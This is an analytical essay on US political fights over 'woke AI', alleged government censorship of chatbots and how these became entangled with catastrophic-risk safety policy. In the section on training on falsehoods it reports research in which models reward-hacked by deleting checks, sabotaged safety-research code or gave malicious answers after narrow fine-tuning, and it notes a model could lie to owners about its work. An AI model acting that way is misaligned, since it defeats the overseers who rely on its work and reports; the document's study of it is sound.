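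The recommendation about leverage goes well beyond the evidence. Any law that allows an agency to fine a company or delay a product gives officials leverage, whether it covers hiring software or tests of what information a model can give about smallpox. New York's insurance regulator had enormous leverage over Lloyd's of London in the *Vullo* case, and the Supreme Court forbade her to misuse it without suggesting that New York stop regulating insurance.

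The Senate Commerce Committee drew a similar lesson in a report on CISA, the federal agency that the election researchers had consulted. It warned lawmakers considering new AI agencies to remember that CISA, created with bipartisan support to protect national security, had in the committee's view become an unaccountable censor. Among its remedies was a narrower one, more transparency about what federal agencies tell private companies. A disclosure rule would expose a White House aide who pressured a chatbot company, but it wouldn't stop a biologist from testing the chatbot.

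House Republicans were not united on this. One day earlier, a bipartisan House task force had published its own AI report, with more than 150 findings and recommendations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024), the task force advised Congress to set guardrails that protect Americans and maintain national security while promoting AI.

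### Sixteen letters

On 13 March 2025 Jordan asked sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Adobe, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defence contractor Palantir, for their correspondence with the Biden administration. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, he wanted communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" from the previous five years, a period that includes the last months of Trump's first term. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes the subject as content moderation and suppression. It reports that Jordan's stated purpose was to find out whether the executive branch had coerced AI companies or colluded with them.

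Press accounts disagree about whether these were subpoenas. Engadget reported that they were, but the Bloomberg reporter Billy House (2025), in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*, and the Benton Institute called them letters. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page also lists all sixteen as letters or requests for information. It uses the label "subpoena" for other demands, including eight from late February and one to Alphabet on 6 March.

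A company that defies a subpoena risks being held in contempt of Congress, while a letter asks for voluntary cooperation. But the companies knew that Jordan could subpoena them next, and one of them had received a subpoena the week before. Jordan suspected the Biden administration of roughly the same tactic, making polite requests that officials could follow with something worse.

The sixteen companies that received Jordan's letters were the same sixteen that had signed the voluntary AI commitments the Biden White House negotiated in 2023 and 2024. Musk's company xAI had not signed and did not get a letter. The signatories had promised to test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks before release and to do research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Jordan could have asked about either promise, but he chose terms from the one about bias.

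### From "harmful bias" to censorship

The committee argues that the government censored AI when officials urged companies to reduce harmful bias, because the urging was coercive and reducing bias changes the lawful content that models produce.

Biden's White House openly urged companies to reduce bias and publicized their promises as an achievement, so no subpoena is needed to show that officials urged this.

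Whether reducing bias changes lawful output depends on the system. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, so an employer who corrects a biased hiring program may just be complying with the law. The committee's argument is stronger for chatbots. A developer who trains a model to avoid stereotypes will change some legal answers, and Americans disagree about which claims are stereotypes and which are unwelcome facts. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the opposite view in a 2025 letter to AI companies, writing that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives", according to his office's *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless and patently unconstitutional”*. He may be right about particular answers, but the disagreement is a good reason to keep officials out of the question.

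Every choice in training changes a model's lawful output, including the choice to leave a bias alone, so changing that output isn't by itself censorship. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are. The developer's own choices are more likely to count as speech, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2024 that a platform can be engaged in expression when it decides what to show its users. By that reasoning, a company that freely chooses to make its model less biased is exercising its First Amendment rights. Jordan's case therefore depends on showing that the companies did not choose freely.

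The public evidence for coercion is thin. *Censorship's Next Frontier* contains no evidence about AI comparable to Rob Flaherty's emails to Facebook or Mark Zuckerberg's letter. The White House commitments carried no penalty for refusing, and xAI stayed in business without making them. Jordan was still asking for the companies' correspondence with the administration three months after his staff had published their conclusion.

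Perhaps the closest thing to a threat came in April 2023, when four federal agencies jointly announced that they would enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. The committee could argue that no company can negotiate freely with the government after such an announcement. *Vullo* gives this argument some support, because the regulator in that case was also threatening to enforce valid laws. But the complaint in *Vullo* described an explicit bargain. A comparable AI case would need an official who threatened a lending or hiring investigation to pressure a company into changing what its chatbot wrote about politics.

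Even if the committee proved that an official had threatened a company, it would still have to show that the threat caused the company to act, and the *Murthy* plaintiffs lost on that question. Companies had their own reasons to worry about bias. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Google included avoiding unfair bias in the AI principles it published in 2018, when Trump was president. Internal emails might show that a company went further than it wanted to because of what a Biden official said, and Jordan was right to think they were the place to look.

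Senator Markey made the same kind of argument against the Trump administration. In a letter his office released, he objected to the July 2025 order that sets political conditions on the AI models federal agencies buy. He wrote that the government should not use its purchasing power to push political viewpoints on technology companies, "including through AI chatbots". One of his examples is poor because it relies on a statement by xAI's chatbot Grok that its maker had tried to train it to appeal to the right, and a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer trained it. But his point about pressure doesn't depend on that example, because a company that rejects the order's terms can lose a federal contract, which is a more definite penalty than anything in the White House commitments.

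### Where catastrophic-risk testing comes in

Little of the evidence concerns work on catastrophic risk. "Harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" are terms from AI ethics, and the science foundation's grants concerned misinformation, a trust and safety issue. Jordan did not ask about bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, and none of the allegations involve an official using a pathogen test to alter a model's opinions. His requests might incidentally have covered some emails about such tests.

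The committee's case applies to catastrophic-risk work only through its objection to government leverage over AI companies. A government laboratory that tests unreleased models would be in regular contact with the companies, and a later administration could use that relationship to make other requests. Critics cite CISA, whose staff were passing on reports of false election posts within two years of its creation. That is a fair reason to write a testing agency's limits into law and to make it disclose what it asks companies to change. But it doesn't show that testers have already gone beyond their job, so anyone who cites Jordan's inquiry as proof that catastrophic-risk work is censorship claims more than his staff documented.

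### What followed, and the midterms

There is little public record of what came of the sixteen letters. The committee's log, which runs to late July 2026, lists no subpoenas or contempt threats following up on them, but it lists both against ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, over the same period. The companies may have cooperated, leaving Jordan no need to press them, or he may have been less interested in this inquiry than in others.

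Jordan put more effort into Europe. In February 2025 he subpoenaed eight technology companies about foreign censorship of American speech. In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, this time including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with the European Commission and EU member states. By then the companies had produced thousands of internal documents and communications with the Commission, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

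Coercion is easier to argue here, because the Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Digital Services Act. The connection with AI safety is weaker, because that law mainly regulates platforms and search engines. xAI had bought the social network X a year earlier, so it may be on the list for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The EU's separate AI Act would be more relevant. It covers discrimination by hiring software as well as catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and an investigator who treated all of it as censorship would be repeating the conflation with a foreign law.

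If Democrats hold the majority when the new House meets in January 2027, Jordan will lose the chair and its subpoena power. The subpoenas he has already issued expire with the outgoing Congress, and a Democratic chair would be unlikely to renew them. Republicans could still publish what they have collected. They could also ask the Trump administration for the government's copies of any emails to AI companies, many of which it holds because it has controlled the agencies' files since January 2025. If a Biden official did threaten a company over its chatbot, the administration may be able to find the message without Jordan's help. Democrats could send the same sixteen companies a similar letter asking what Trump's officials have told them about their models' politics.

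## "Woke AI" and Elon Musk's version of AI risk

Critics of "woke AI" can make their case by asking a chatbot an awkward question and posting the answer, whereas Jordan's staff needed private emails to make theirs. "Woke AI" can mean at least three things.

"Woke AI" can mean political slant, where a model's answers across many questions are closer to one party's views than to the other's. This slant can be unintentional. The term can also mean a diversity instruction, where a developer deliberately makes a system vary the race or sex of the people it depicts, or a refusal policy. The Washington Times (2023) describes early complaints about refusals. Conservatives posted examples of chatbots that would not give one side of disputes about climate change or gender identity, and in one viral test ChatGPT declined to say a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. A refusal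 is weak evidence of slant, since a model that won't write campaign slogans for anybody treats both parties alike.

### Gemini's pictures

The best evidence for the charge from an actual product is the Gemini failure that prompted Jordan's first AI inquiry. In early February 2024, Google let Gemini users request pictures of people, which a separate model, Imagen 2, generated. Users soon asked for Vikings, ancient Romans, American founding fathers and couples in 1820s Germany, and Gemini struggled to produce white people. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024) describes another request, for which Gemini put African and Asian faces in Wehrmacht uniforms. Gemini also appeared to refuse to draw white people at all, according to Gizmodo (2024).

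Elon Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024). Google switched the feature off on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

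Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users worldwide who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnic group. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as pictures of the founding fathers. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He denied that the company had wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

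This confirms much of the charge, since Google did tune for diversity on purpose and the tuning overrode historical fact. Raghavan doesn't explain how the feature got through testing, when a few requests for pictures of Vikings would have exposed the problem. Critics may reasonably suspect that people at Google were reluctant to raise it.

Google was trying to correct a real fault, though. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, reports that image models show women in caretaking roles and men in technical ones more often than employment figures justify. Smith wants more work on such biases but calls Google's attempt to correct them "a bad intervention". The episode was AI ethics work done badly, and it was unrelated to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

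### Measuring the slant

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned significantly towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

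Democrats agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. Still, the study measured what readers perceived, and an accurate answer can look partisan when the parties disagree about the facts. Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted only fifteen months after the Viking pictures, so the diversity instruction behind them was a poor guide to how Google's models answer political questions. Simply telling models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, particularly among Republicans.

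Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked whether such tests measure a fixed property of a model. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time.

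They then repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent. In a follow-up test on 30 questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no stated identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, and when asked to describe that person, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. So part of the measured slant seems to come from models fitting their answers to the kind of person they guess is asking.

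Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether developers have trained models to resist conservative users in particular, and found the reverse. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for a self-described Republican, with a correlation of 0.80, though across only six models. The baseline lean is still real. Few people state their party before asking about tariffs, and those who don't may well get the answer a model would give a professor.

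A third study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tried to define neutrality before measuring it. It gives each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much each side of an issue approves of it. It discards an answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Of the answers left, it calls the one with the smallest gap between its two scores neutral. Suppose three answers about gun control score 0.9 and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, and 0.3 and 0.3 with supporters and opponents. The third is discarded because the second scores higher with both sides. The second is neutral because its scores are equal, while the first answer's scores differ by 0.5.

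In one study, 7,434 participants rated 1,600 answers to 200 prompts taken from real Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues. By default, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side. xAI's Grok did not, though it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5 percent on average, and people liked them only slightly less than answers that took their own side. The study covers only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, so it does not show how to handle an established fact that annoys one side.

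Other researchers disagree about Grok's political leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that grouped it with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model among eight. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the issues in Sweden's election that year. Only Grok's answers matched the positions of the Social Democrats and the prime minister's right-wing party, the Moderates, equally.

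The censorship charge depends more on where the slant comes from than on how large it is. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an essay by the software executive Jon Stokes, argues that chatbots are "woke" mostly because of the last stages of training, which rely on human raters. He calls the raters a small group of unelected people, probably young engineers and very likely adherents of "a controversial moral system", and he accuses effective altruists of "catechizing the bots". Stokes is right that this part of training gives developers great influence over a model's values, but he is guessing about who the raters are. The OpenAI paper he quotes describes about 40 contractors, and in a small survey of them more were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American.

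*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest is bound to lean left. If so, the critics would be right that safety training brings progressive politics with it. But that claim is hard to square with six models that gave recognisably conservative answers when a user asked as a Republican, or with Grok's defaults.

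### The order and the guidance

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). At the event, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

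The last condition is more lenient than the order's title suggests, because a company can satisfy it by disclosing its judgments, for instance by publishing the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation). A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December memo by the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), gave agencies the detailed rules. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results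 of bias tests. Bias tests are thus on the optional list, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* presents the memo as an order to vendors to measure political bias.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May to put both principles into every new solicitation and order for a language model. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there where feasible. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

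Critics object that the order sets ideological terms of its own. Its definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars and voters disagree about how much systemic racism explains, and a truthful model would have to describe that disagreement, so the concept is a strange item on a list of things that corrupt a model. Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas could mean in practice. Hall, who co-wrote the slant study, complains in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not said how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid sliding into government censorship. Vought seems to have seen part of the problem, because he left out "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle.

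Smith goes further, arguing that the administration now treats any attempt to reduce discriminatory outcomes as ideological interference. She cites a hospital algorithm that gave Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients because it predicted costs rather than illness. Researchers removed the bias by changing what it predicted, which did not sacrifice truth. But the order doesn't cover the hospital algorithm, which isn't a language model. Her example is a better argument against Sacks's dismissal of state laws on algorithmic discrimination as "ideological meddling" than against the procurement rules.

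She also writes that the order tied the safety policies of AI models to a "leftist woke agenda". The order's published text contains neither that phrase nor the word "safety". The optional list in Vought's memo does put safety filters and content moderation in one item, so a vendor might have to explain a filter that blocks nerve-agent recipes to an agency checking for political bias. Under the memo, the vendor would only have to disclose the filter, not switch it off.

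### Musk's argument

Musk worries about both woke AI and AI catastrophe, and he thinks woke AI can cause a catastrophe. Many other people who complain about woke AI think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. On 16 December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he posted: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." In *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*, Prakash (2023) connected the post with reports that Musk was recruiting researchers for a new laboratory.

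Musk has given two accounts of how the danger would work. In one, a developer forces a model to assert things that conflict with what it has learned, and the conflict makes its behaviour unpredictable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a "politically correct" AI could "go insane and do terrible things". His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep its nature secret from them, and it concluded that it could obey both orders by delivering them dead.

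In the other version, the model sincerely adopts a bad rule and follows it to its logical conclusion. On Joe Rogan's podcast in the autumn of 2025, Musk imagined an all-powerful AI that had learned that nothing is worse than misgendering someone. He concluded, as quoted by SPORTbible, that such an AI might eliminate all humans because then nobody could be misgendered. Catastrophic-risk work often makes the same argument about a very capable system that takes a badly chosen goal literally, but Musk replaced the usual arbitrary goal with a progressive one.

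In early 2024 a user asked Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini said no. Musk called this "extremely alarming". Thalen then reported, in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*, that Grok gave the same answer. Trump's order the following year still included the Gemini exchange as one of three examples of what DEI does to AI. Gemini's answer is absurd, but a chatbot's reply to a trick question doesn't show that the system has a goal it would act on.

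Musk's remedy is an AI that seeks the truth above all. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build one called TruthGPT. He said it might be "the best path to safety", because, he argued, an AI that wants to understand the universe would find people too interesting to destroy. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he also warned of "civilizational destruction" in the interview. He has also said that he used his only private meeting with President Obama to ask for AI regulation. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) cites experts who doubted that Musk would be a neutral judge of bias. Musk also had a commercial interest, as his company xAI launched that July and released Grok in November.

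Patel questioned Musk's remedy, pointing out that Soviet and Nazi physicists were rigorous about physics and that nobody would have wanted them to gain power on that account. Musk answered that these were probabilities rather than certainties and that trying was better than not trying. Patel then raised reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on the test that its training rewards, for example by deleting a program's checks instead of fixing the program. He said this has little to do with politics. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. That test works for rockets, but, as Patel told him, a model can follow the laws of physics perfectly and still lie to its owners about what it has done.

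Even on Musk's theory, political correctness is a small part of the problem. HAL's orders conflicted because it had to keep a military-style secret. Companies routinely tell chatbots to be honest and also to keep some instructions confidential. If such contradictions drive an AI mad, they could do the same to an ordinary customer-service bot.

### Does training on falsehoods spread?

Experiments since 2025 support part of the theory. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and suggestions of Nazi leaders as dinner guests. The researchers called this "emergent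 misalignment". The effect disappeared when they repeated the training with requests for insecure code for a computer security class.

OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that training models on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, made them behave badly in others. Further training on a few hundred correct examples was enough to reverse the damage. That November, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the bad behavior from spreading beyond cheating.

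So Musk was right that teaching a model to give false answers in one area can corrupt it in others, and he said so more than two years before most of this evidence existed. But none of these teams trained a model on progressive falsehoods. The control experiments also suggest that the damage depends largely on what the behaviour implies about the model's character. Giving insecure code to a trusting customer implies malice in a way that giving the same code to a teacher doesn't. A model trained to use a transgender person's chosen pronoun may learn this as courtesy, and then there is no reason to expect the same damage. Refusing to tell an ethnic joke involves no false statement at all. Musk's argument best fits the kind of "woke AI" seen in Gemini's Vikings, where tuning led the system to misrepresent facts.

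### Grok's record

xAI has tested the remedy in public. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had changed its system prompt without authorisation to dictate a response on a political topic. This was close to what Musk had warned about, a chatbot made to push a political claim, except that the claim came from the right.

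In early July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had been live for about 16 hours for leading Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. One was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Removing a progressive constraint had not made Grok truthful. Days later users noticed that the new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed the instructions again.

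On 14 July the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine days later, Trump signed the order on woke AI. The order lists three embarrassing answers from AI models, none about Hitler, which gives some support to those who say it demands neutrality from only one political side.

In January 2026 Grok failed in a different way. X users had discovered that it would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Several governments opened investigations. British ministers threatened action against X, and Musk accused them of looking for an excuse for censorship. Truth-seeking doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because a system can edit a photograph exactly as the user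 asks and still badly hurt the person in it. Preventing it is the job of trust and safety teams.

### Two fears in one person

These failures did not persuade Musk that catastrophe was less likely. In October 2023 he told Rogan that an AI could decide to aim for human extinction if it had the values he believed had ruined downtown San Francisco. The next day he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*. In another conversation with Rogan, he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. In the same answer, which Sportskeeda transcribed, he worried about a "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering.

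Musk has also backed regulation that would have bound his own company. In August 2024 he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, although he said it was a tough call that would upset some people. Most of the industry's investors were fighting the bill. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow frontier development, Musk posted "Dario is right". Seven months earlier, he had joked to Patel that Anthropic would turn out to be "Misanthropic". The post didn't commit xAI to anything, so his support for SB 1047 is better evidence that his concern about AI risk is sincere.

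Musk cut Twitter's moderation staff and attacked progressive content rules for years, and he asked for AI regulation throughout. He is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people who want rules against AI catastrophes want them as a way to police speech. But he also ties content rules to the fear of extinction, as Andreessen does in his manifesto. Andreessen treats that fear as another excuse for control, while Musk says in interviews that content rules are one of the things that could kill everyone.

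## Whether Biden-era policy invited the conflation

The Biden administration also combined rules about content with rules about catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, dealt with biological weapons, labels for AI-generated pictures and racial discrimination. So one explanation of the conflation is that Biden's officials grouped these issues together and critics accepted the grouping.

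### What Executive Order 14110 contained

The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it is instructions to federal agencies, with deadlines. Section 2 sets out eight principles, including that AI must be "safe and secure" (2(a)) and that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights (2(d)).

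| Section | Subject | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Testing | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes testing guidelines; the Energy Department builds tools to assess nuclear, chemical and biological threats |
| 4.2 | Frontier-model reporting | Developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
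| 4.4 | Biological weapons | Agencies study the risk and set up screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| 4.5 | Content labelling | The Commerce Department reports on watermarks, records of origin and ways to detect AI-generated content |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Agencies act against discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing |
| 10.1 | The government's own AI | The White House budget office writes guidance for agencies |

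Section 4.2 imposed a new legal duty on companies building "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four months to reach the higher figure, so the duty concerned only a handful of companies.

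Section 7 placed no comparable duty on AI developers. It mostly directed agencies to enforce existing civil rights law and publish guidance on how that law applies to software that screens tenants or job applicants.

So far the order looks like a set of separate policies, but Biden's drafters mixed them in a few places. They put content labelling next to the provisions on biological weapons in section 4, titled "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology". They also defined red-teaming in section 3(d) as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs" before mentioning unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

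Critics had more grounds to object to Section 10.1(b)(viii). In it, Biden told the budget office to recommend testing and safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. In the item just before, he told the office to work on recommendations for outside testing with CISA, the agency that Republicans in Congress accused of censorship. "Misleading" and "inflammatory" can describe an opinion as easily as an error. But these were recommendations to agencies about AI that the government uses, and a government has wide freedom to control the output of its own chatbots. Trump relied on similar authority over federal purchases for his order on woke AI.

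### The Blueprint, the NIST framework and the company pledges

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. It lists five protections, starting with "safe and effective systems" and protection from algorithmic discrimination. The announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), gives examples of people it was meant to help, including fathers wrongly arrested because of facial recognition and Black patients kept from kidney transplants by an AI system. None of the examples involves a weapon or a loss of human control.

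"Safe" here is a term from AI ethics. In the Blueprint's text, which Digital Policy Alert's *US* (2022) reproduces, a safe system is one that developers have tested before release, in consultation with "diverse communities", and may decide not to release. Someone testing AI systems for pathogen risks could use much of the same wording for a different purpose. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) noted that the document was non-binding and was not government policy. It became more important a year later, when Biden told the budget office in section 10.1(b)(iv) to draw on it for the minimum practices that agencies must follow, including steps against algorithmic discrimination.

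NIST distinguished safety from bias more clearly, although it wanted developers to deal with both. Its voluntary risk framework, excerpted in its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. One is "safe", meaning that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Another is "fair – with harmful bias managed".

The idea of covering safety and bias in one framework came from Congress, not Biden. A law enacted on 1 January 2021, while Trump was still president, told NIST to write the framework and to define terms including safety, fairness and bias. Trump had vetoed the defence bill that contained this instruction, but for reasons unrelated to AI, and large majorities in both parties overrode him.

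In July 2023 the White House announced the first of the voluntary commitments that later determined who received Jim Jordan's letters. Seven companies agreed to security testing, watermarks, and public reports covering effects on fairness and bias, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. Intercountry's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, a fuller version of the same news story, reports that the testing would look for bias and discrimination as well as for systems that could "self-replicate". JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* describes the commitments as echoing the Blueprint.

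The clearest case of bundling resulted from Section 4.1 of the order, which required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework. That companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks, beginning with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists hateful content, harmful bias, and "information integrity", which covers content that may not distinguish fact from opinion or that people could use in disinformation campaigns. NIST covered these subjects, which conservatives associated with censorship, but left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, including much of what catastrophic-risk researchers feared most.

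### How bundling could have invited the attack

Shared vocabulary is the simplest part of the argument. A reader who looked up what a federal "red team" would do would find discriminatory outputs at the top of the definition, and would have to read much further to reach the provisions on DNA screening.

The government also gave work on fairness, disinformation and weapons to the same offices. NIST wrote about all three and housed the new AI Safety Institute, which it said it had set up to continue efforts begun under Biden's executive order on AI. A Republican who distrusted NIST's publications on bias had little reason to trust the people there who tested AI for safety.

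Coalition politics probably encouraged this. Biden could not expect a divided Congress to pass a broad AI law, and an executive order that pleased civil rights groups, labour unions and security officials had more supporters than one about pathogens alone. He promised workers a say in AI development through collective bargaining (2(c)). He also told officials to consult the director of the White House Gender Policy Council on which AI specialists the government should recruit (10.2(a)). Each addition appealed to part of his coalition but gave Republicans another reason to dislike the whole order.

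Republicans attacked Biden's AI order as a whole. In December 2023 Trump promised a crowd in Iowa that he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, presenting the two as connected. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the entire order, including its frontier provisions, on his first day back in office. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the revocation was section 2(ggg) of an order that rescinded dozens of Biden's actions.

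Some effective altruists in the safety community anticipated part of this in 2022, when the arguments were about image generators and GPT-3. In online discussions, they warned that companies were damaging the field by calling their content filters "AI safety". They expected conservatives and libertarians who already distrusted social media moderation to dismiss work on extinction risk along with the filters, and they suggested using separate names. Others replied that people had been arguing over the word "safety" since before the filters existed, and that blocking a few pictures would make little difference.

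The warnings were right about the reaction. But they attributed it to companies and came a year before Biden's order, which suggests that "safety" had begun to sound like "censorship" with little contribution from Biden.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of catastrophic-risk work, blames other activists for the conflation. He writes that people worried about extinction first called their cause "AI safety", that factions worried about bias and misinformation took over the name to borrow its intellectual authority, and that the same thing then happened to "AI alignment". His sequence is too neat, since researchers were using "alignment" for a technical problem years before chatbots made "safety" a political word. Still, it is striking that he sees the camp he criticizes as the victim of the conflation.

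### Reasons to think it mattered less

The timing weakens the case for blaming the order, because Andreessen put "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" on his list of enemies two weeks before Biden signed it. He could have had the Blueprint or the company pledges in mind, but his manifesto argues from the history of ideas and doesn't rely on either.

The frontier provisions were also legally separable from the rest. Biden based the reporting duty in section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, while section 7 relied on civil rights statutes. A later president could have deleted section 7 without affecting section 4.2.

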